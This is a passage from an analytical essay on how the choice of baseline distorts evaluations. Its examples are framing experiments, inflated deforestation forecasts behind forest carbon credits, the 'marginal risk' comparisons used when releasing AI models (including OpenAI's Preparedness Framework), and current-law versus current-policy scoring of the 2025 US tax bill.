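But the proposer often writes the options too. Suppose the proposer points out that the modest scheme that follows a rejection has a 10% chance of failing and leaving no homes at all. Both options could now produce no homes, so the MaxMin reference point drops from 40 to 0. With plain probabilities and the 1992 estimates, the chance of success that an approver using MaxMin requires falls from 61% to about 40%. For someone who goes by averages, it falls only from 40% to 36%. Pointing out a small risk in the alternative can therefore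 help the plan much more than the risk justifies. The proposer need not lie, since most alternatives have some chance of failing. The smallest probability in the experiment was 5%, and Baillon and colleagues doubt whether people would still use MaxMin if the worst outcome were very unlikely.

The experiment didn't test how people respond to a baseline given by an interested party. The subjects saw only payoffs and probabilities. The model's six rules also depend only on those numbers and on what the person already has, so none covers someone who adopts a suggested baseline, a personal goal or an earlier result. Many of the same people might have measured from 100 if somebody had told them that 100 was normal.

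### Comparisons that someone else supplies

Researchers in public administration have come closer to this situation by giving people a performance figure and something to compare it with. Olsen's *Compared to What?* (2017) tested how such comparisons affect citizens' judgments of public organisations. He surveyed 3,443 Danish citizens, using separate experiments for comparisons with the organisation's own past and with other organisations. He found that comparisons with other organisations were almost twice as important as comparisons with the past. He also found some evidence that unfavourable comparisons had more effect than favourable ones. Olsen notes that managers could use comparisons to manipulate how the public sees their performance.

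Citizens rarely approve plans, though, and may be less used to such figures than the people who do. *How Historical and Social Comparisons Influence Interpretations of Performance Information* (Webeck and Nicholson-Crotty, 2020) reports similar experiments with 300 professional managers in the United States, half from the public sector and half from the private. They had worked for 25 years on average, and almost a third were responsible for more than 1,000 employees.

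In one experiment, the managers read that 77% of students at a high school had passed an English exam, and rated the school's performance from 0 to 100. One group received only this figure. The other four groups also read that the pass rate had risen or fallen by 2% since the previous year, and that the school ranked third or seventh out of ten comparable local schools. In a second experiment, with a 79% pass rate in maths, each group received at most one comparison, and the groups given a comparison with other schools read only that the school was in the top or bottom half.

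| Comparison given | Mean rating, English | Mean rating, maths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 | 76.1 |
| Better than last year | – | 74.4 |
| Worse than last year | – | 73.9 |
| Top half of local schools | – | 78.2 |
| Bottom half of local schools | – | 63.3 |
| Better than last year, top half | 74.4 | – |
| Better than last year, bottom half | 60.3 | – |
| Worse than last year, top half | 73.5 | – |
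| Worse than last year, bottom half | 62.6 | – |

Learning that the school was in the bottom half lowered the rating by 12 to 14 points. None of the other comparisons made a statistically significant difference, and managers in the two sectors responded similarly.

A proposer who presents past results to such managers would gain much more by leaving out a bad comparison than by adding a good one. In the maths experiment, managers who saw no comparison gave the school an average rating that was close to its pass rate and almost as high as the average from managers who learned that it was in the top half. Perhaps some of them put the slider near the number they had just read, which would mean that they had no reference point of their own for exam results.

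Webeck and Nicholson-Crotty conclude that managers may care less about past performance than citizens do, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. The change from last year was only 2%, chosen because it was typical of Indiana schools, while the ranking moved by four places out of ten. A drop of 10% might have affected the ratings more. With about 60 managers in each group, the experiments could also have missed a small effect that would show up among Olsen's thousands of citizens.

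The lower ratings also may not come from a change in reference point. A manager may not know whether 77% is a good pass rate, and learning that six of ten similar schools did better is evidence that it isn't, so marking the school down is reasonable. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give every manager the full ranking and vary only which part the description emphasised. The managers also had no plan to approve, and the comparison came from a researcher with no stake in the rating.

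### What an approver can learn from the choice of baseline

Even a baseline that adds no new fact about the plan can be informative, because someone chose it. This is the main objection to treating every effect of wording as a mistake. It goes back to experiments by McKenzie and Nelson in 2003, described in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017). People who saw a cup with liquid up to the halfway mark were more likely to call it "half empty" if it had started full, and "half full" if it had started empty. Other people, who received only the description, tended to guess the starting level correctly. The two phrases describe the same amount of liquid, but a listener can infer from either one what the speaker was comparing it with.

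Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, turn this into a general objection to how psychologists usually apply invariance. Psychologists usually require any two logically equivalent descriptions to lead to the same decision. Sher and McKenzie point out that a listener learns how the speaker chose to describe a fact as well as the fact itself. If speakers tend to choose different descriptions in different circumstances, that choice carries information. Two descriptions should have to lead to the same decision only if they carry the same information, including what the listener can infer from the speaker's choice.

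The mathematics is a simple use of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Let "A" and "B" be the two descriptions and C some fact that matters to the listener:

- if P("A" given C) is greater than P("A" given not C),
- then P(C given "A") is greater than P(C given "B").

In one of their experiments, participants rolled a die six times and described the result. Some had a die with five black sides and one white side, and others had the reverse. The researchers had weighted some of the dice so that the rarer colour came up often. When three rolls came up black and three white, 83% of participants described the result in terms of black if black was the rarer colour on the die, compared with 36% if it was the more common one. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than they would have expected.

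A listener can learn a good deal about a die from a speaker's choice between two equivalent sentences. Suppose the listener knows that black and white each came up three times, and thinks black is equally likely to be the rarer or the more common colour. If the speaker says "black came up three times out of six", the probability that black is the rarer colour rises from 50% to 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. If the speaker mentions white instead, it falls to about 21%.

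Listeners seem to make such inferences without noticing. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full glass and an empty one, and asked them to pour water from one to the other and then set down either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". People asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to pick the glass that had started full. In follow-up questionnaires, participants showed no awareness that the experiment was about how they interpreted the phrase.

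A speaker's wording can also reveal their opinion. Sher and McKenzie asked people to describe a research team to a supervisor. Some had read that the team was brilliant and took on difficult projects, and others that it was incompetent, but the proportion of successful projects was the same. People were much more likely to mention the success rate of the brilliant team and the failure rate of the incompetent one. A supervisor who thinks better of a team after hearing about its "success rate" is therefore responding to a kind of recommendation.

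The same may be true of the disease problem. In unpublished experiments that Sher and McKenzie report, people read a full description of both programmes, said which they preferred, and then described the programmes for a committee. Of those who preferred the sure programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. If the committee initially thought either preference equally likely, hearing "saved" would raise the probability that the speaker favoured the sure programme to about 63%. If the speaker is an epidemiologist with no stake in the decision, the committee then has a reason to lean towards that programme.

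### How much of the effect comes from inference

Leong and colleagues tested whether these inferences alone can produce the effect of wording. They asked 414 students to imagine recruiting a high school basketball player whose performance was "quite unusual". Students who read that the player had made 40% of his shots rated his value at 4.93 on a scale from 0 to 10, while those who read that he had missed 60% rated it at 3.42.

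Another group read the same descriptions but estimated how a typical player performs instead of rating this one. Those who read "made" thought that a typical player makes about 42% of his shots, and those who read "missed" thought about 49%. The researchers then passed each estimate to a new student, who read that the player had made 40% of his shots and missed 60%. Although the new students all read this same description, they rated the player at 5.50 if their estimate came from someone who had read "made", and at 4.46 if it came from someone who had read "missed".

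So the inferred standard was enough to create a difference of about one point, compared with a point and a half for the original wording. In standard deviations, the difference was about half as large, 0.40 instead of 0.81. Leong and colleagues could not rule out that the two effects were equal, but wording may also work in other ways, for example through the pleasant associations of "made".

If people rely on the wording because they lack knowledge, those who know more should be less affected by it. In a second experiment, 364 people imagined that they were scouts for a professional basketball team and rated a possible recruit described as having either made 60% of his free throws or missed 40%. They also rated a medical treatment that 85% of patients survived or from which 15% died, and took a six-question basketball quiz. The wording changed the player's rating by an estimated 2.27 points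 among people who got every quiz question wrong and 0.56 points among those who got every question right. The estimated effect on the medical treatment's rating barely changed with basketball knowledge, from 2.46 for those who got every question wrong to 2.38 for those who got every question right. The pattern held only for women, as men showed no effect of wording on the player's rating at any level of knowledge.

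This suggests that a housing committee is harder to sway with a chosen baseline if its members know how many homes similar towns build. It doesn't suggest that senior or intelligent approvers are harder to sway in general. Leong and colleagues point out that experts may still rely on the wording when they don't know the specific quantity, which could explain why physicians respond to how researchers describe treatments.

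Inference probably can't explain everything that prospect theory explains. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiment with the imagined bonuses of 1,000 and 2,000, the two groups had different starting amounts, and it's hard to see what either group could have learned from the wording that would justify opposite choices. Sher and McKenzie say that the evidence is too sparse to tell whether information in the wording is important in choices between a sure thing and a gamble, and they present their own experiments as preliminary. Their argument is strongest when the approver has a single figure and doesn't know what is typical.

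### When the proposer wants approval

All these inferences depend on the speaker's choice of words varying with the facts. A speaker with no reason to mislead will usually mention the die's surprising colour, but one who gains when the listener believes that black is rare will say "black" regardless. Since the listener would then hear "black" in either case, the word is no evidence, and Bayes' rule leaves their belief at 50%. A listener who mistakes this speaker for a neutral one will still move to 70%.

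The same applies to a proposer who compares the housing plan with the 100 homes promised last year. If a neutral official makes this comparison, the approver can reasonably infer that people were counting on those homes. But if the proposer would have used whichever baseline won approval, the comparison shows only what the approver already knew, that the proposer wants the plan approved. Somebody did promise 100 homes, but the proposer's choice to mention the promise is not evidence that it is the right standard.

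People can choose persuasive wording without any training. Sher and McKenzie's participants were more likely to describe both programmes in the disease problem in terms of lives saved when asked to persuade a listener to choose the sure programme than when asked to argue for the gamble. Sher and McKenzie worry that this task was too artificial to show how people normally speak, but it is fairly realistic for a proposer seeking approval.

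*Friend or Foe?*, a conference poster by Leong and McKenzie, tests whether listeners still infer a reference point from a speaker's description when the speaker gains from misleading them. In each of 73 pairs of students, a "messenger" who knew the reference point chose one of two equivalent descriptions, and a "guesser" tried to work out the reference point from it. For the first 16 rounds, both scored a point when the guess was correct. For the next 16, the guesser scored for a correct guess and the messenger for a wrong one. In the cooperative rounds, messengers chose descriptions that matched the reference point and guessers drew the right conclusions. In the competitive rounds, the messengers' choices no longer depended consistently on the reference point, and the guessers no longer drew different conclusions from the two descriptions.

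This is encouraging because it means people can stop trusting a cue when it becomes unreliable. But the scoring rules made the conflict of interest obvious to the students, who also received feedback after each round. An approver may see only a few plans a year from a given proposer and may never find out what would have happened under a different decision. The two sides also usually share some interests. A housing department wants its plan approved, but it also wants homes that people can live in, so its choice of baseline may be partly informative and partly meant to persuade. The approver has to judge how much of each, which the students did not have to do.

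An approver who assumes that a baseline was chosen for a reason will sometimes be wrong, even when the speaker is cooperative. In the three experiments in *Speakers’ choice of frame based on reference point*, many people deliberately described a glass of water by comparing it with its earlier level. But their choice of words also shifted when the researchers exposed them to an irrelevant reference point, and almost none reported this influence.

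Even an approver who discounts the proposer's choice as evidence may still feel the difference between a gain and a loss. The guessers in *Friend or Foe?* had to name a reference point, but they were not asked how good or bad an outcome seemed. In a review of framing research, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) observe that framing effects are powerful but not inevitable, because people can always redescribe an issue for themselves. An approver could do this by calculating the housing plan's gain or loss from baselines of 0, 40 and 100 before voting. That would show whether the preference depends on the baseline, but it might not settle which preference to act on, as Tversky and Kahneman's puzzled respondents to the disease problem found.

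## Baselines that describe what would happen without the plan

For many decisions, the approver most needs the counterfactual baseline, because the decision can only change what differs between the plan and its alternative. This baseline is also unusually easy to distort. Anyone can check that the town has no new homes yet, or look up the proposer's promise to build 100. But if the plan goes ahead, the alternative never happens, so nobody can check the forecast of it. An approver who rejects the plan can see what happens without it, so the forecasts that go untested are those for approved plans.

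A bent forecast gives the approver a false belief about the alternative, so it works even on someone who cares only about end states.

### One forest and three forecasts

Suppose a project protects a 10,000-hectare forest for several years, and the forest still loses 200 hectares. The project's reported effect is the loss someone forecast would happen without the project, minus those 200 hectares.

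| Forecast loss without the project | Actual loss | Forest left | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 hectares | 200 hectares | 9,800 hectares | 100 hectares saved |
| 600 hectares | 200 hectares | 9,800 hectares | 400 hectares saved |
| 1,200 hectares | 200 hectares | 9,800 hectares | 1,000 hectares saved |

If the first forecast is right, the third makes the project look ten times as effective as it was, and the forest is the same size either way. Write B for the forecast loss, C for the loss that would really have occurred without the project, and O for the loss that did occur with it:

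- reported effect = B − O
- true effect = C − O
- exaggeration = (B − O) / (C − O) = 1 + (B − C) / (C − O)

A forecast error can produce a much larger percentage error in the reported effect. For a project that really saved 100 hectares, doubling the forecast from 300 to 600 hectares quadruples the reported effect. Even a 10% overestimate, 330 hectares instead of 300, raises it by 30%. The problem gets worse as the project achieves less. With the same 10% error, a project that really saved 20 hectares would report 50, and one that saved nothing would report 30.

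### How forest projects earn credits

Forest carbon credits are probably the best-measured case of this problem. A carbon credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project has removed from the atmosphere or kept out of it. Companies and individuals buy credits to offset their emissions. Projects that prevent deforestation are usually called REDD+, short for "reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation". *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* (West, Alford-Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports that they supply nearly a quarter of the voluntary carbon market.

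The first generation of these projects used four methods approved by Verra, which runs the largest certification scheme. The methods follow similar steps. The project's experts first choose a reference area of other forest that should face the same pressures as the project. Two of the methods require the reference area's exposure to known causes of deforestation to be within 10% of the range in the project area. Another allows 20%, and the fourth sets no limit.

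The experts then measure how fast the reference area lost forest in the past, usually over a period that starts five to ten years before the project. From this they forecast how much forest the project area would lose without protection. Some forecasts extend the historical average, while others come from regressions or simulations. Once the project has run for a while, the experts measure how much forest the area has lost and subtract this from the forecast. The project receives credits for the difference.

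A project developer therefore earns more by predicting a worse outcome without the project. The bodies that certify the forecast also gain financially when more credits are issued, so they have less reason to be sceptical than an approver should. Buyers could in principle be sceptical, but very few can have any idea how fast a particular patch of Peruvian forest would disappear. They are like the managers who had no standard of their own for exam results.

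### What independent evaluations found

*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations of 44 first-generation projects, which made up 45% of the projects producing credits by 2020. The evaluators found unprotected land that resembled each project before it began, for instance in elevation, slope, travel time and forest cover, and measured how much forest that land later lost. They ignored the projects' own forecasts. One of the methods pairs 0.09-hectare plots inside the project with plots in the same country and type of ecosystem. It repeats the matching 100 times with different random samples so that the result doesn't depend on a single set of pairs.

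In total, the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations support, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.4 to 26.5. The average of the individual projects' ratios was lower, at 4.1, because some of the largest issuers had some of the most inflated claims. Without the nine largest issuers, the overall ratio falls to about 4. The average of 4.1 may also understate the overclaiming a little, since it leaves out projects that seem to have saved no forest, for which the ratio isn't meaningful.

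Most of the 44 projects did reduce deforestation. Thirty-six lost less forest than the matched land, although the difference was statistically significant in only 12. The other eight lost more, one of them significantly. Two projects in Madagascar and one in Peru claimed less than they had achieved. Julia Jones, one of the researchers, says in the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* that "bad credits" do not necessarily mean "bad projects". A plan can be worth approving even if its reported effect is false. The exaggeration probably still hurt the good projects, because the market has shrunk to about a quarter of its 2022 peak of $2 billion since evidence of overselling spread.

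*Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares each of 52 projects with a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of similar areas without a project. A summary by iDiv, the German research centre where one of the co-authors works, gives results for 66 separate project units, of which 21 lost significantly less forest than expected and 11 lost more than their controls. In 18 of the 52 projects, the baseline was far higher than the data supported, and most Colombian projects claimed a risk of deforestation more than ten times the independent estimate. The 48 projects with public credit data had issued up to 228 million credits by the end of 2022, of which about 35 million probably represented real reductions. Tang and colleagues estimate that evidence supports 13.2% of tradable credits.

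This evidence partly overlaps with the 2026 synthesis, because Swinfield and colleagues include an evaluation by Tang and colleagues among their six. But some of the researchers behind the synthesis also worked on each of the other five, so it helps that a team from outside this group found much the same thing.

The independent estimates also describe a world nobody observed, and they could be wrong. The evaluators may have missed some difference between project land and the land they matched it with. For example, they had no direct data on what the land was worth and used travel time to healthcare as a rough substitute. According to Swinfield and colleagues, however, a hidden factor would need several times the influence of the strongest measured one to undermine the evidence of over-crediting. Loggers and farmers whom a project drives away may clear forest elsewhere. If they clear the matched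 land, the project looks better than it is, which would hide some over-crediting.

### Easier forests and gloomier models

Some in the industry attributed the gap to differences between maps instead. Evaluators mostly use global satellite maps, while projects make their own local ones. If the global maps miss a lot of clearing, evaluators will underestimate how much forest would have disappeared without the project. In 36 project areas, Swinfield and colleagues found that the global map they used showed more loss, not less, with a median of 0.26% a year compared with 0.17% in the projects' own reports. With a broader definition of forest, the two sources didn't differ significantly. The researchers couldn't repeat the comparison in the reference areas, because projects rarely report deforestation rates there.

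They did find a problem with where the reference areas were. One project in Peru used land immediately outside its boundary, where the average travel time was 13.8 hours, compared with 25.5 hours in the project. Forest covered 78% of the reference area at the start of its measuring period, compared with 95% of the project. People can clear forest more easily when it is easier to reach, so the project would probably have lost less forest than the reference area even without protection.

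The same pattern appeared across the 17 projects with usable maps, where the reference areas were significantly more accessible and less forested than the projects. In 82% of cases, the reference area included places that were easier to reach than anywhere in the project. The reference areas lost a median of 0.69% of their forest a year, while the land that the evaluators matched to the projects lost 0.41%. This last comparison is weaker evidence because the difference was not statistically significant and the two rates cover different periods. The reference areas' losses came from the historical period before the project, and the matched land's losses came from the years when the project was running.

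To see how much each source of error contributed, Swinfield and colleagues started from the independent estimate for these 17 projects and swapped in the certified figures one at a time.

| What the calculation uses | Median avoided deforestation per year |
|---|---|
| Matched land and project losses, both from the global map | 0.18% |
| The project's own figure for its losses | 0.20% |
| The project's reference area in place of the matched land | 0.64% |
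| The reference area's losses, adjusted for the project's own maps | 0.35% |
| The certified claim, including the forecasting model | 0.95% |

Using the reference areas instead of the matched land tripled the result, although the reference areas lost only about 1.7 times as much forest. This follows from the formula above, in which most of the extra loss in the baseline becomes extra avoided loss in the claim.

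The researchers attribute the remaining gap to the forecasting models. The step from 0.35% to 0.95% accounts for 78% of the total exaggeration, but the 0.35% is uncertain because it depends on the assumption that the projects' own maps show less deforestation than the global map in the reference areas, by the same proportion as in the project areas. Without that adjustment, the models account for the step from 0.64% to 0.95%, about 40% of the exaggeration. Both the choice of land and the choice of model seem to matter a great deal, but nobody knows the exact split.

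Developers have wide freedom to choose a model. In *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets*, West, Bomfim and Haya (2024) calculated baselines for four real projects using each of Verra's four methods. On average, a project's highest baseline was more than 14 times its lowest. A developer could pick the highest without breaking the rules or falsifying anything. Swinfield and colleagues also found that better choices were often available. For four projects, one of the approved methods gave results that did not differ significantly from the independent estimates.

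### Biased selection and honest error

Deforestation is hard to forecast even when the forecaster has nothing to gain, because it depends on elections, beef prices and new roads, among other things. Swinfield and colleagues cite comparisons from regions without a crediting programme, where actual deforestation differed from predictions by as much as 100%. Models of where and how quickly forest will disappear can also be very inaccurate. West and colleagues describe an examination of nine projects in which the best model reproduced past deforestation with an accuracy of only 11.7%, and three scored below 1%.

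Of the 44 projects, 32 had statistically significant over-crediting, and only three claimed less than they had achieved. Honest errors of this kind should make estimates too high for some projects and too low for others, so that they roughly cancel out across a large portfolio.

Selection can produce such a lean even when every forecast is unbiased. Suppose the forest in the earlier example would really lose 300 hectares without protection. Four modellers forecast the loss independently, and each is right on average, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 100 hectares. If the developer always uses the highest of the four forecasts, the baseline will be about 403 hectares on average, assuming normally distributed errors. The project will then report saving about 203 hectares, when it actually saved 100.

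Developers can also choose which forests to enter into the scheme. West and colleagues describe this as adverse selection because developers know more than certifiers about the real threat to a piece of land, and credits therefore attract them to forests that face little danger but are forecast to suffer heavy deforestation. A rule that is accurate for the average forest will then be too generous for the forests developers choose.

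A one-sided error doesn't prove that anyone selected a favorable baseline. If a government cracks down on illegal clearing across a whole country, every forecast from the previous decade will be too high. Reference areas that are easier to reach than the project may also have an innocent explanation, since projects tend to be in remote places and almost any neighboring land is nearer to a road. That comparison is biased whether or not the developer noticed. The choice of method is more direct evidence of selection, since West, Bomfim and Haya's work suggests that projects have tended to use the approved methods that give higher estimates.

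A buyer loses the same amount of money whether the baseline is wrong through honest error or because the developer ran several models and kept the worst forecast. Better models reduce honest error but do little to stop a developer from picking a forecast, so newer rules no longer let developers choose the reference area.

A good forecast was possible. West and colleagues say that only one of 12 projects in the Brazilian Amazon, on the land of the Suruí people, had a baseline whose trend matched an independent estimate. Its developers had used local knowledge and tested their model properly. An honest baseline makes it easier to see whether a plan works, but the project still failed as illegal miners and cattle ranchers moved into the territory.

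### Added risk from releasing an AI model

Developers of forest conservation projects want the difference from the baseline to look large, because it is the benefit they are selling. A company that wants to release an AI model wants it to look small, because it is the danger the model adds. Both gain from a pessimistic baseline. If the forest would have been cut down anyway, the project saved a lot of it, and if criminals can already get all the help they need, one more model does little harm.

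The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term "marginal risk" for the added risk of releasing a model openly compared with the risk from existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. Its size depends on which alternatives one includes. As a made-up example, suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack will be 2.0% once the new model is out.

| What attackers can use in the baseline | Risk in the baseline | Risk added by the release |
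|---|---|---|
| No digital tools | 0.5% | 1.5 percentage points |
| Internet search | 1.0% | 1.0 percentage point |
| Search and the company's previous model | 1.5% | 0.5 percentage points |
| Search, the previous model and rivals' models | 1.9% | 0.1 percentage points |

The company could truthfully report any of the four figures in the last column. An approver who reads that the model "adds 0.1 percentage points of risk" needs to know that the baseline already includes several other AI systems, one of them from the same company.

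Researchers have not settled on one baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk from attackers who don't use language models, based on historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgement, and then estimates how much risk language models add. This method doesn't work for scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system, because there is no earlier version of that danger to use as a baseline.

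*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also favours marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, but notes that the right baseline is often unclear. It could exclude current AI systems, include them all, or include only those of the company's competitors. The paper calls for measuring absolute rather than relative differences. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks already kill far more people.

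Another baseline is the same model released in a different way. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) suggests comparing an open release, in which anyone can download the model, with one in which people can use it only through the company's own service. I think companies have more reason to leave out this comparison than any other.

A model might add almost nothing to what people can already do with rivals' models, and a restricted release would add even less. But the comparison is difficult because users can sometimes get around the safeguards on a company's own service.

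### What an internet-only comparison measures

Studies of marginal risk are often called uplift studies. Typically, one group of people attempts a task with an AI model and the internet, and another group has only the internet. The *International AI Safety Report* describes early studies of this kind, with chatbots from 2023, in which people without AI found information relevant to biological weapons at similar rates to people with it. Hong and colleagues' February 2026 trial with biology novices also used an internet-only comparison.

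The difference between two such groups estimates how much the model helps people of that skill on that task, compared with the internet alone. Even if the group with the model does much better, an older model might have helped them just as much, and the new release would then change little. Researchers would need a third group with the older model to measure how much more the new one helps.

It is also easy to read too much into a finding of no difference between the groups. It could mean that both failed or that both succeeded, and it would be alarming if both had succeeded. Even if both groups find information at the same rate, they might not do equally well at a laboratory bench, where they have to notice what has gone wrong and fix it.

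*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that tests for biological and cyber risks typically compare a model's answers with what people can find by searching the web, sometimes implicitly. It also says that comparing a new model with other available models has some value, but not as the only comparison.

### The case for counting only added risk

If criminals can already easily get what a model offers them elsewhere, withholding it prevents very little crime and deprives everyone else of its benefits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this argument for open-weight models, those whose trained parameters anyone can download. It recommends the most intensive checks for open releases that exceed the best closed models, but criticizes most evaluations for still not comparing models systematically with existing tools.

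Without a baseline, it's easy to blame a model for dangers that existed before it. A chatbot that can write a convincing fraudulent email is less alarming given that people write them too and spam filters catch both kinds. The comparison should therefore include existing defences, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* argues, along with any new ones that people are likely to build in response.

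For a single release, it makes sense to use a baseline that describes what would happen without it, because a refusal can prevent only the risk that the release would add. An approver who refuses because the total risk is high may give up the release's benefits for almost no gain in safety.

### OpenAI's fixed and moving baselines

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is OpenAI's policy for models that could help cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It uses a fixed baseline for some decisions and a moving one for others.

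A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Because that year is fixed, OpenAI can't argue that a new model falls below High on the grounds that last year's model was nearly as helpful. The High level for AI self-improvement is likewise measured against how productive OpenAI's researchers were in 2024. For cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, and the definition gives no year.

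A baseline fixed at a past date is hard to reproduce. Nobody can now give a test group the internet of 2021, because search results contain text written by language models and many people are used to asking a chatbot first. As the date recedes, the baseline becomes more of a forecast, like the ones for the forests.

The baseline OpenAI uses to judge its safeguards can change with what other companies release. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds when it makes recommendations. If a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's,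 and share information to support its claim that they are.

Fortune (2025) reports that this clause drew criticism. The conditions prevent two companies that both follow the rule from repeatedly undercutting each other, because each has to stay more careful than the other. But a third company that follows no such rule could lead both to lower their caution to just above its own level.

The condition on overall risk also does not specify a baseline. In the made-up example, suppose a rival's release raises the yearly risk from 1.0% to 1.9%, and looser safeguards at OpenAI would raise it further to 2.0%. Measured from the 1.9% baseline, OpenAI's change adds only 0.1 percentage points. OpenAI would both propose the change and judge whether the increase is small. Its leadership decides on the advisory group's recommendations, and a committee of its board oversees the process.

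These terms may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the framework's April 2025 update when it announced that the company's model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

### How small steps add up

The main objection to marginal risk is that small increases can accumulate, because each model a company releases joins the existing tools that form the baseline for the next. Suppose an approver accepts any release that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the current yearly risk. Twenty releases could each pass and together add 2 points, which the approver might never have accepted in one step. If the limit is relative, and each release may raise the current risk by 10%, twenty releases could multiply it by 6.7.

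The *International AI Safety Report* warns about this layering of minor risks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* goes further, saying that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. The relative limit allows such growth but doesn't make it inevitable, because some releases add no risk and better defences can bring the total back down.

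Open-weight models make the problem worse because nobody can recall them. A company can withdraw a closed model from its service, which removes it from the baseline, but an open-weight model stays there permanently and may become more dangerous after its release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. If users can get around such a model's safeguards, its better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and others can weaken the safeguards further by training the model more. A test on the day of release may therefore understate the risk the model brings into the next comparison.

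Companies can include models that don't exist yet in the baseline. Suppose two companies are each about to release an equally capable model. The yearly risk is 1.0% if neither does, 1.9% if one does and 2.0% if both do. Each company can say that the other will go ahead anyway, so its own release adds only 0.1 percentage points. Both then release their models, as predicted, and the risk rises by 1 point, although their estimates add up to only 0.2 points. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes the danger that each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

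Each company's calculation is right if it can't influence the other. But a forecast of what a rival will do is as hard to check as a forecast of deforestation, and the rival may be going ahead only because it expects the other company to do the same. For a regulator who can stop both companies, the alternative is a world with neither model, so the added risk is the full percentage point.

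## Baselines that redefine the current situation

Measuring a plan from the current situation avoids the need to forecast what loggers or rival companies will do, but the current situation is ambiguous too when a change is due. Suppose a bus fare is $2 today, and the city has voted to raise it to $3 in January. The mayor now proposes $2.50 instead. Passengers would pay 50 cents more than they do today, but 50 cents less than the city's existing rules require. People who agree on these figures can still disagree about whether the current situation means today's fare or today's rules, which already include the rise.

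Whenever a temporary benefit, price or service is about to end, the baseline can assume either that it will end or that it will continue. Someone who wants to keep it benefits from assuming it will continue, because keeping it then seems to cost nothing. In 2025, the United States Senate argued over this choice, which affected how several trillion dollars were counted.

### Two baselines for the same tax cuts

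The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 lowered income taxes, but many of its cuts for individuals were due to expire at the end of 2025. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which Republicans put forward in 2025, made most of them permanent. It also added new tax cuts, increased spending on the military and the border, and reduced spending on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes.

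The Congressional Budget Office, a nonpartisan agency that estimates the cost of bills for Congress, normally uses a current-law baseline. The agency's 2025 report *The Budget and Economic Outlook* describes this as a projection of the budget if tax and spending laws "generally remained unchanged". The tax cuts' expiry dates were part of the law, so this baseline assumed that taxes would rise in 2026. Extending the cuts would give up that extra revenue.

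A current-policy baseline assumes that today's policies will continue, even those set by law to expire. Taxes stay at their 2025 level in this projection, so extending the tax cuts counts as no change.

Write E for the amount that extending the old cuts adds to the deficit, compared with letting them expire, and N for the net effect of everything else in the bill:

- reported effect on a current-law baseline = E + N
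- reported effect on a current-policy baseline = N

Senate Democrats asked the Congressional Budget Office about the bill's finance title, which contained the taxes and most of the Medicaid changes. Swagel (2025), the office's director, replied on 29 June in *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* that the title would add nearly $3.5 trillion to deficits over 2025–2034 on the office's usual baseline. In a footnote, he wrote that it would reduce deficits by $0.3 trillion on the baseline the Senate was using to enforce its budget rules.

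The estimates for the whole bill show the same gap. On 28 June, the Congressional Budget Office (2025) estimated that the bill would reduce deficits by $507.6 billion relative to the Senate's baseline. A day later, it estimated that the bill would increase them by nearly $3.3 trillion relative to current law (Associated Press, 2025). The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Score Shows Senate OBBBA Adds Over $3.9 Trillion to Debt* converts the first estimate to current law and gives a more exact figure of $3.253 trillion before interest. Extending the old cuts therefore accounts for the difference of about $3.76 trillion between the two estimates.

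The table uses these figures to measure both passing and rejecting the bill, assuming that the old cuts expire if the Senate rejects it.

| Baseline | Change in deficits if the bill passes | Change in deficits if the bill fails |
|---|---|---|
| Current law | +$3.25 trillion | 0 |
| Current policy | −$0.51 trillion | −$3.76 trillion |

In both rows, the bill leaves deficits $3.25 trillion higher than rejection does. A senator who read only that the bill "saves $508 billion" would not learn that rejecting it would save much more on the same baseline.

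The gap stayed about the same after the bill changed. In July, the Congressional Budget Office (2025) estimated that the enacted version would add $3.39 trillion to deficits relative to current law. House Budget Committee Democrats' *CBO Confirms the Republicans’ Big Ugly Law Explodes the Deficit*, a partisan summary of the office's figures, lists both an increase of $3,383 billion and a reduction of $380 billion. These figures exclude Social Security and the Postal Service, but they are again about $3.76 trillion apart.

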